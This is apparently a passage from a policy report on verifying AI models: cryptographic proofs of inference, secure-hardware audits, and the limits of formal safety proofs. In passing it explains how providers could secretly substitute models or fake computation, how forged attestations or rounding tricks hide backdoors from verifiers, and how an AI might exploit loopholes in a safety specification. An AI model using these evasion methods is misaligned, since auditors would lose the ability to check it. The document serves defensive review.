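*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The laws are similar so far because Illinois copied so much from California and New York. Where they differ, a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a report within 72 hours satisfies all three.

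A conflict with Washington is more likely. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The federal draft would stop states from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but not from regulating what happens once a model is in use. The Illinois audit covers both, since the framework deals with internal use as well as public release, so courts would probably have to decide which parts Illinois could still enforce.

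Under the Illinois law, a developer could instead comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's and the state agency has approved it for this purpose. The White House accord would not qualify, because it imposes no requirements. Under the federal draft, both the audits and the ban on state rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. A developer might undergo only four or five federal audits before states were free to impose their own again.

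## The case for cryptographic checks that reveal no secrets

The Illinois law lets an auditor read a developer's secret documents, but the public still has to trust the auditor's account of them. With cryptography, a developer could prove certain facts about its weights while keeping them secret, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the developer or an auditor. Developers often resist outside checks to protect their secrets, so a check that reveals none would remove much of the conflict.

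So far, researchers have concentrated on proving which model produced an answer. A user of a commercial service receives only text, so the provider could save money by swapping in a weaker or compressed model without the user noticing. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), it could also skip some of the model's layers, drop the earlier part of a conversation, or resend an old answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service, which passes prompts to other companies' models, could secretly use a cheaper one, and that an attacker could tamper with the answers.

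### Fixing the weights without showing them

The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer computes it with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any amount of data into such a string. Nobody knows how to find two sets of data that give the same string, so the developer cannot later change even one weight and claim the result is the committed model.

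A plain hash hides data only if nobody can guess the data. If the secret were just "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing.

A developer usually commits to a large model with a Merkle tree. It splits the weights into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code is left. To show that one block belongs to the committed model, the developer reveals that block and one code from each level of the tree, which is only 30 codes for a billion blocks.

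A reviewer who has the weights can compute the commitment and print it in the audit report. A reviewer with only black-box access can instead ask for a proof with each test answer.

### Proving that the model gave an answer

The developer now has to prove that it knows weights which match the commitment, and that a model with these weights gives this answer to this prompt. It does so in four steps:

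1. It runs the model and records every intermediate number.
2. It commits to this record, as it did to the weights.
3. It responds to random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any step of the calculation were wrong.
4. It masks its responses with random numbers, so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

The third step works because a random check of a calculation can take far less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 5,120 rows and columns, is *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 134 billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list *r* of 5,120 numbers and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 79 million. The two results always agree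 if *C* is right. If any entry of *C* is wrong, they can still agree by luck, but the chance is at most about one in 2 billion in an arithmetic with about 2 billion possible numbers, like the one *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses for a system of this kind.

This simple version requires the checker to see the matrices. In a real system, the developer reduces the claim about a whole product to a claim about one random combination of its entries, and uses the commitment to prove the value of that combination. The developer works backwards from the answer, layer by layer, until the only claims left are about the committed weights and the prompt. For steps that are not multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

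The developer generates each challenge itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It can't adjust its numbers to suit a challenge, because any adjustment would produce a different challenge. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check at any time. Cryptographers call a compact proof of this type, with the masking included, a zkSNARK.

Without the masking, the weights would gradually leak. Sable doesn't use masking, so each of its proofs reveals the encoded weights at 153 random places in every column. Solberg calculates that a user who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out every weight. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

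With masking, a user learns nothing about the committed weights except that they gave this answer to this prompt. If the user forwards the prompt, answer and proof to someone else, that person learns the same. But in Sable, the user must see everything the model read, including any instructions the developer placed before the prompt. Many companies keep such instructions secret, and Song's system aims to hide them too.

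### Proving a test score

A developer can combine such proofs to support a claim about a whole test, as Tobin South and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer proves the model's output for every item in a public test, then packages the proofs into a certificate showing that a model with fixed, hidden weights achieved the stated score. Outsiders can check the certificate instead of running the test themselves or taking the developer's word for the score.

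The developer whose model refused 4,950 of 5,000 requests for help with growing a dangerous virus would have to prove that the model produced the 5,000 answers and that the count is correct. If a second model decided which answers were refusals, the developer would also have to prove that the second model produced those decisions.

A certificate of this kind can still mislead, because the developer might run fifty sets of questions and publish only the most flattering result, with a valid proof. A reviewer can prevent this by choosing the questions after the developer has committed to the weights.

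The early systems were too slow for the largest models. According to Solberg, a 2024 system called zkLLM could handle language models with up to 13 billion weights, taking just under fifteen minutes per run.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and academic co-authors released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces zero-knowledge proofs for a much larger model. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model from Meta that anyone can download. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. The amount of work FlashProve does depends mainly on that smaller number.

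Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give these measurements:

| Step | Who does it | Time or size |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Developer, once per 16 million or so requests | 39 minutes |
| Download the commitment | Outsider, once | 6.5 MB |
| Prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | Developer, on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) | 221 to 226 seconds |
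| Download a proof | Outsider, for each request | 18.78 MB |
| Check a proof | Outsider, on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |

This comes to about 110 tokens a second. Proving a single request runs at only 17 tokens a second, so it is faster for the developer to collect requests and prove them together afterwards. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's post, as reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

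Proving an answer currently takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, with the higher figure for a heavily loaded service. A developer would need dozens of times as many GPUs to prove every answer, but proving one in a thousand would raise its GPU bill by only 7 to 10 per cent. At these speeds, one H100 would take about 13 hours to produce proofs for a test of 5,000 full-length requests, and an outsider's computer would take almost 24 hours to check them.

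Claude helped write FlashProve, and Anthropic considered its choices hard to audit. The team therefore proved three properties of the protocol in Lean: an honest proof passes, a false one almost never does, and a proof reveals nothing about the weights. FlashProve has a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and both gave the same result on every test proof.

Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. This matters more to the developer than to the public, because a bug in that program could break the masking and leak the weights, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

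### What FlashProve leaves out

A proof covers at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English. Many conversations are longer, and an AI agent working on a software project may read and write thousands of times as much. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

By default, a FlashProve proof also checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the given text. Solberg explains that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random draw by which a model normally picks each token, and a reply the provider cut short would pass as complete. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random draws and the stopping rule, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But the largest models Solberg tested with it have about 32 billion weights, less than a tenth of Maverick's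 total.

The arithmetic is a harder problem. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs change the order of the steps depending on how many requests they are handling, so the same model can give slightly different numbers for the same prompt. A proof needs one exact answer, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

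The whole-number version of a model does not always behave like the original. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version predicted a different most likely next token from the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Such differences may not affect the quality of the answers much. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the conversion may not preserve refusals of dangerous requests equally well. If a developer plans to serve the whole-number version, reviewers should test that version.

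Song objects that these systems prove something about the whole-number version, which customers do not get today. FlashProve-Next leaves the ordinary service unchanged and checks a random selection of its calculations afterwards, accepting any result that rounding could explain. But in its default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Its main full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time. The start-up Attestable announced another system in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, that system also relies on whole-number arithmetic and handles about 16,000 tokens.

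### Checking a random sample

A developer does not need to prove every answer if outsiders mainly want to catch regular substitution of models. Suppose 1 per cent of answers come from a substitute, and an outsider picks 300 answers at random for proof. Each pick has a 99 per cent chance of missing the substitute, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

The developer has to fix the answers before the outsider picks which ones to check. It could publish a commitment to each day's answers and let users confirm that theirs are included. The outsider could then draw the sample by public lottery. The developer must prove every answer drawn, and a missing proof counts as a failure. If the developer could choose the sample, it would choose 300 honest answers. If it could secretly repeat the draw, it would need only about 20 attempts on average to get a sample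 without a substitute.

A developer that generates its own random choices by hashing can make such attempts with very little computation, so the proof needs a much larger sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and still requires the chance of successful cheating to stay below about one in a trillion. If half of the computation is false, each sample halves the chance that the cheating goes undetected, and 105 samples are enough. If a tenth is false, 691 samples are needed. FlashProve-Next draws 691 samples from each of three groups of checks.

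The number of proofs does not depend on how many answers the service gives. If a service gives a million answers a day, each 1,024 tokens long (FlashProve's limit), proving 300 of them would take one H100 about 47 minutes. Proving all of them would take 108 days of GPU time.

Rare substitutions are much harder to catch. If one answer in a thousand comes from a substitute, 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of catching one, and the outsider needs about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the developer switches models for a single answer in a million, a sample of 300 almost always misses it.

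The calculation also assumes that checking an answer from a substitute model always exposes it. By default, FlashProve proves only one token of an answer, so a check would often miss the substitute. If the substitute chose the same token as the real model 80 per cent of the time, 300 checks would catch a substitution only about 45 per cent of the time. Honest developers could also trigger false alarms. At the disagreement rates Solberg reports, a developer that served the ordinary model but tried to prove its answers with the whole-number version would fail about 20 to 28 of the 300 checks. By comparison, only about three of the 300 answers from the cheating developer in the calculation would come from a substitute. The scheme works properly only if the developer serves the version it can prove and the proof covers the whole answer.

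Sampling can also make each proof faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a record of the computation and opens only a few randomly chosen paths through it. This cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds for an image-recognition network and for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, but the user is more likely to miss a small change to the computation.

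### Running an audit inside secure hardware

A developer can avoid most of the overhead of proving by running the model on hardware that provides evidence of what it runs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explains the mechanism, called attestation. As the computer starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software that loads and reports the final hash. A separate server compares this hash with the one for the approved software, and releases the key to the encrypted weights only if they match.

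Anthropic designed its system to protect its weights and users' data, but the same mechanism can support an audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a system in which the developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions. The hardware runs a test program that both sides can inspect beforehand, then signs a statement identifying the program, the model and the result. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard tests on a Llama 3.1 model.

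Attestation requires an outsider to trust much more than a cryptographic proof does. Song's list of what must be trusted includes the chip maker's secret keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Attestation also ties an audit to particular chips. Anthropic acknowledged that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established, so it would have to rely on its suppliers to protect the data centre and the software that separates one virtual machine from another.

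Physical access is a particular problem in an audit because the developer may own the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They used it to extract the keys that Intel's secure processors use to sign attestations. A developer with such a key could forge the result of an audit. The developer and auditor could reduce this risk by putting the machine somewhere neither controls, but they would then have to trust whoever guarded it.

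### Proofs about training data

A proof about a model's answer takes the finished weights as given, so it can't verify how the developer trained them. Some safety claims depend on the training, such as the claim that the developer left virology papers out of the training data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a verifier can check a developer's claims about the data used to train a model. The developer hands over a record of the training run, including the data in order, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier retrains the model over selected stretches and compares the results with the saved copies. Another test needs less computation. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a saved copy does not show the advantage on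 data that the developer says it had just used, the record is probably false. The developer must also commit in advance to the source of its random choices, so that it can't adjust them to make a false record fit.

Retraining a few stretches of a training run takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but it can miss a small deception. If the developer hides harmful data in one of a thousand stretches and the verifier retrains 30 at random, the verifier has a 97 per cent chance of missing that stretch. A small amount of data may be enough to plant a backdoor.

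With this method, the verifier also receives the training data and the saved weights, so the method lacks the secrecy that makes cryptographic checks attractive. The developer could keep both hidden by running the verifier's program inside secure hardware, but this requires trusting the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle hide them without secure hardware, but proving the entire training of a leading model is still impractical.

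### Which model ran, and whether it is safe

Critics can fairly object that these proofs show which model ran, not whether it is safe. For example, FlashProve can prove that instructions for making a nerve agent came from the model the developer committed to. A developer could advertise its proofs as a sign of safety, and customers might believe it.

Supporters can reply that every reviewer needs to know whether the model examined is the model in use, and other methods often require them to take this on trust. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verifying AI, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. With daily proofs, an auditor or user could tell when a service had modified the model that third parties evaluated, so that their results no longer apply. The proofs would also help developers notice if an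 employee or intruder had tampered with a model, which gives developers their own reason to adopt the method.

A commitment to the weights alone, however, would not reveal that somebody had switched off the gate that blocks nerve-agent instructions, since the weights would stay the same. The developer would therefore have to include the gate, and any other filters, in the computation it commits to and proves.

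Outsiders also cannot ask for proofs of answers they never receive. A company could prove every answer it gives to customers while its own researchers used a copy without the gate. Razzaq mentions that regulators might use FlashProve to make sure companies serve only approved models. To rule out a secret copy, regulators would also need to know where all the company's AI chips are and what each one is doing.

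## Whether a proof about a network shows that the system is safe

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer, but not whether that model is safe. Supporters of formal proof would establish safety with a theorem. A theorem can pass every check and still leave people unprotected if its statement is too narrow, one of its assumptions is false, or the running program's arithmetic differs slightly from the mathematics. Large networks and new architectures may have no safety proof to check.

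### What the proved statement covers

Most proofs about networks concern small changes to an input. Suppose a network labels colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each stored as 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255. A typical specification is that the label stays the same if every value changes by at most 2.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a verifier proved that the label stayed correct under every change of up to two steps. A network trained for changes of up to eight steps scored lower on both measures, at 57 and 35 per cent.

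These theorems cover only images very close to the photographs tested. A new photograph needs a new proof, and moving the camera slightly can change some pixels by far more than eight steps. Researchers can write specifications for camera movement too, but those in one set of competition problems cover a movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

In another set, small networks classify sentences, such as medical queries, after a separate program has turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated reworded versions of each sentence, partly with a language model, and took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The specification requires the network to put every point in the box in the right class. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases and found violations in 662 of them. A successful proof does not cover the program that produces the 30 numbers, and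 a user might still choose a rewording that falls outside the box.

### Proofs about the wider world

Defining "harmless" is much harder than drawing such a box. Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone will soon manage it for the most serious dangers. They point to current uses of formal verification, such as the check by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on the design of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. The check covered design faults, but a short circuit could still have ended the mission. By one estimate, about 80 per cent of the risk in a Mars mission comes from sources other than software and programming faults.

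Proving safety is even harder in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harm from a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Critics reply that this would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate data about its initial state. When scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

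However, a guarantee doesn't always need a simulation. A DNA synthesiser that provably makes only sequences on an approved list has a simple specification, so the proof would be fairly easy. Biologists would have to decide what goes on the list, and safety would depend mostly on their judgement. Researchers who needed a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

Omohundro has replied to critics that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. Each branch of engineering already has tested models and design rules. He now mainly emphasizes protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that an attacker with stated abilities cannot extract a cryptographic key.

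Proving that a program has a specific property is a more modest goal than proving that it is safe, and a programmer who supports proofs for ordinary code has given an example of the difference. It is possible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but nobody knows how to prove that a series of harmless-looking messages from it won't trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database. That proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

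Both sides therefore accept proofs about well-defined software and disagree mainly about how much of the world anyone can describe precisely enough for a proof. An outside reviewer should welcome a developer's proof that its data centre cannot leak the model's weights, but the model could still help somebody make a nerve agent.

### A theorem about a cautious guardrail

When a developer supports a new design with a theorem, the reviewer also has to examine the theorem's assumptions. For example, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about a guardrail, a program that estimates the chance that an AI's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

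The difficulty is that several theories about the world may fit the data and predict different amounts of harm. A Bayesian system starts by giving each theory a probability, called its prior. It then raises or lowers this probability according to how well the theory predicts the data, and the result is called the posterior. Here is an invented case with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm it predicts | Product |
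|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 8% | 50% | 0.040 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

Adding the products gives an average risk of 6.7 per cent. The guardrail is more cautious and treats the risk as 50 per cent, because it picks the theory with the largest product, which is B. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. If C is the true theory, the guardrail underestimates the risk until it has enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much that is.

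This result requires independent observations from a source that never changes. An agent that learns as it acts changes the data it receives, so Bengio and colleagues prove another version without this requirement. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. In the example, an α of 5 per cent keeps A and B and gives an estimate of 50 per cent, while lowering α to 1 per cent also keeps C and raises the estimate to 90 per cent. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the estimate is never too low.

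That condition is hard to meet in practice. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. To be 95 per cent sure of the bound, α must be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.005 per cent. Guardrails with a low α blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1, because the guardrails blocked few actions. The limit on the risk of each action also matters. An agent that took 25 actions in a row, each with a 10 per cent risk of explosion, would have a 93 per cent chance of exploding.

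The theorem also depends on good records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which one the guardrail has learned. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it could treat tampering with the records as a harm and block it.

### What LawZero has published since

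Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design a system reliable enough to serve as such a guardrail. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explained the idea for a general audience in *The Scientist AI* (March 2026). They want to increase a system's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means of acting.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues followed with a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system estimates the probability that statements are true. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after people act on its predictions.

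They prove an upper limit, *C* × *R*, on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how badly each one does on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the limit is 100 per cent and the theorem guarantees nothing. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether the two numbers are really small.

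The argument for a small *R* is that a catastrophe would require many false reassurances that are consistent with one another. Bengio's version, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. If a random predictor had an even chance of approving each dangerous step, it would approve 50 in a row about once in 10¹⁵ tries. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a single hidden aim or blind spot could cause all 50. The July paper accepts that a hidden aim might exist in the weights, but argues that training never rewards it for causing harm. The paper does not address mistakes caused by too little data, which could include a shared blind spot.

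The argument also doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries or agents built on top of the predictor. The July paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished method. It also leaves the definition of harm to the designers, and acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes the work as a formal case, "not an absolute guarantee", and mentions experiments that could test the assumptions it rests on.

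### Which assumptions an outsider could test

A proof checker could confirm the algebra in these theorems. It could not confirm that a particular trained network meets their conditions, which an outside reviewer would have to examine in other ways:

| Assumption | What a reviewer could do | What that would establish |
|---|---|---|
| The true theory is among those the system considers | Test its predictions on new data | Bad predictions count against it, but good ones don't prove it |
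| The observations are independent | Examine how the developer collected them | Often enough to show that the assumption is false |
| The network's probabilities match the exact ones | Compare them on small problems where the exact answer is known | Little about large problems |
| Training ignored the consequences of predictions | Read the training code and the records of how the developer chose the final version | A good deal, given inside access |
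| Training rarely produces a dangerous predictor | Train many and test each one | A limit of one in a million needs about three million runs without a failure |
| The definition of harm is right | Read it and look for missing cases | A judgement, which other reviewers may dispute |

Inside access probably helps most with checking the assumption about training. Bengio and colleagues call their formal version of it "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". But the training code alone may not show whether the assumption holds. If a developer tries five versions on customers and keeps the one with the best effects, the developer has selected a predictor for its effects, even if nothing in the code refers to them.

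### When the program differs from the mathematics

Many verifiers model a network as if it computed with exact numbers. The program that runs the network rounds its results at almost every step, so a theorem about the exact network may be false for the program. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient way to use this difference to find inputs that break a robustness claim "proved" by a complete verifier, which always reaches a verdict given enough time. It also shows how to construct architectures and weights that cause wrong results from an incomplete verifier, which may give up without a verdict.

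In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding in a verifier's calculations to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed completely. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁷ and then subtracting 10¹⁷ gives 0, while subtracting 10¹⁷ before adding 1 gives 1. A dishonest designer can use such a sum to build a switch that stays off in the verifier's calculation but turns on in the running network.

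Their defence changes the weights slightly, which disrupts the exact cancellation that the trick needs, but they expected other numerical attacks to get past it. For a more general fix, Jia and Rinard recommend modelling every rounding step accurately or conservatively. In a conservative calculation, the verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, and widens the range to allow for any order of the steps. The bounds get looser, so fewer proofs succeed, but those that do also hold for the program. The verifier PyRAT offers this protection on ordinary processors, but its developers don't promise it on graphics chips, which large networks usually need.

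A verifier can do its own arithmetic correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the network in use. Researchers later built networks whose answers change in a particular computing environment, and got wrong results from every sound verifier they knew of. A proof therefore has to specify the number format, software and hardware as well as the weights. A developer avoids most of this problem by serving a whole-number version of its model, like the ones used for cryptographic proofs.

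### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best evidence comes from the VNN-COMP competition, in which the organisers run every verifier on machines of equal cost. In 2026, 13 verifiers attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It found a violation in 1,182 and proved the property in the other 1,982.

The overall share hides large differences. Nearly a third of the problems were the sentence problems, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights each. These are the winner's results on some of the other sets:

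| Task | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

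The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A verifier can handle 67 million weights when only two inputs vary, yet it left more than a third of the problems on tiny vision transformers unsettled. Those transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models, and Llama 4 Maverick, the model used to test FlashProve, has about five million times as many weights as they do. More computing power would settle some of the remaining problems, but the number of cases to check soon grows beyond what the added power can handle.

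### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one. These counts include reports of a violation without a valid example, and Agate's developer partly blames a late bug in the code that writes out examples. Even so, a reviewer should be cautious about relying on a single verifier's result.

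The true number of errors may be higher. As *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) explains, most test problems have no known right answer, so a false claim of proof goes unnoticed if no other verifier can find a violation. The competition accepts a claim of proof unless another entrant produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems. No other verifier proved more than 123 or found a violation, so ACT got full marks. ACT may have an excellent method for these networks, or its bounds may contain an error. It gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, which is a good reason to ask for certificates.

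One remedy is to test verifiers on networks in which researchers have planted hidden violations. On the 60 problems of this type in 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and the winner received one, its only penalty. Ladner and colleagues also hope to eventually require a machine-checkable certificate with every claim of proof.

Rounding complicates even the scoring, because an input may narrowly break the rule in the verifier's arithmetic but obey it in the organisers'. Since 2026 the organisers have accepted, without penalty, examples that fall short of breaking the rule by at most 0.0001, but they don't count them as evidence against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so no test of this kind can settle the closest cases.

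### New kinds of layer

For each operation in a network, a verifier needs a rule that turns limits on the operation's inputs into limits on its output. New architectures often introduce operations that nobody has written a rule for, or whose existing rules are too loose.

Suppose a new layer multiplies two values, *x* and *y*, that both depend on the input. A programmer might multiply their lowest values to get the product's lower limit and their highest values to get its upper limit. This works for positive numbers but can fail when a value is negative, so tests with only positive numbers would miss the mistake. For example, if *x* lies between −1 and 2 and *y* between 3 and 5, the rule gives a range from −3 to 10, but the product can be as low as −1 × 5 = −5. A verifier with this rule could "prove" that the output never falls below −4.

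The correct rule is to calculate all four products of the end points, here −3, −5, 6 and 10, and take the smallest and largest. It is sound because the product is linear in *x* when *y* is fixed, and linear in *y* when *x* is fixed, so its extremes occur where both are at end points of their ranges. This argument is short enough to prove in Lean, and one proof can be reused for every network with such a layer.

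A sound rule for bounding an operation's output may still be too loose to be useful. If a layer multiplies a value between −1 and 1 by itself, multiplying the endpoints gives a range from −1 to 1, although a square is never negative. This looseness builds up from layer to layer until the verifier can prove nothing. Developers of verifiers therefore look for tighter rules for each operation, and every new rule needs its own proof. The traffic-sign networks in the competition contain a step that jumps between values. Only three verifiers settled any of the problems on these networks, and none proved that a property holds.

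### What AI provers change

AI has made proofs much easier to find, as the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a mathematician with a doctorate by 2026, but AI progressed faster than they expected. AI can also write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers and came second in the competition, ahead of verifiers that research groups had developed for years.

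AI provers should help most with new architectures. An AI could propose a rule for an unfamiliar layer, prove it in Lean and add it to a verifier, perhaps within days. Reviewers would not have to trust the AI if the verifier also produced certificates for an independent checker. But no prover can help when even the shortest proof is too long to write down.

The critics mostly expected AI to help with proving. Their doubts were about modelling the world and specifying what people want from the AI. A better prover can make a bad specification more dangerous. For example, a model that never answers meets a specification that forbids it from outputting a certain passage, and an AI told to build a system and prove it safe might find less obvious loopholes of the same kind. People can use AI to search for these loopholes before they rely on the proof, but they still have to recognise a bad result.

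Human reviewers still have to decide which harms the specification must cover, whether the assumptions are believable, and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### A checklist for reviewing a developer's proof

A reviewer who receives a safety proof could work through these steps:

1. Write out the formal statement in ordinary words, including every definition, and compare it with what the developer tells the public.
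2. Look for a useless or plainly dangerous system that would also satisfy the specification. If one exists, ask the developer to strengthen it.
3. Work out which inputs the theorem covers, and estimate how much real use, including deliberate misuse, falls outside them.
4. List the assumptions and mark each one as proved, tested or merely judged plausible. For those that nobody has proved, ask what evidence would show them to be false.
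5. If the theorem depends on how training worked, inspect the code, the data and the records of how the developer chose the final version.
6. Check whether the proof concerns exact numbers or the rounded arithmetic of the actual hardware and software.
7. Run the formal proof or certificate through an independent checker. If the developer has only a verifier's verdict, try other verifiers and search for counterexamples.
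8. Give the verifier some networks with planted violations, built from the same kinds of layer, and see whether it wrongly declares any of them safe.
9. Ask for a proof of the bounding rule for every new kind of layer, and try the rule on negative numbers, zero and extreme values.
10. Confirm that the proof covers the weights, filters and settings in use, and agree which changes would require a new one.
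11. Publish the conclusion with its limits, such as "this filter never lets these passages through", and object if the developer advertises it as proof that the model is safe.

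## How much access a sound review needs

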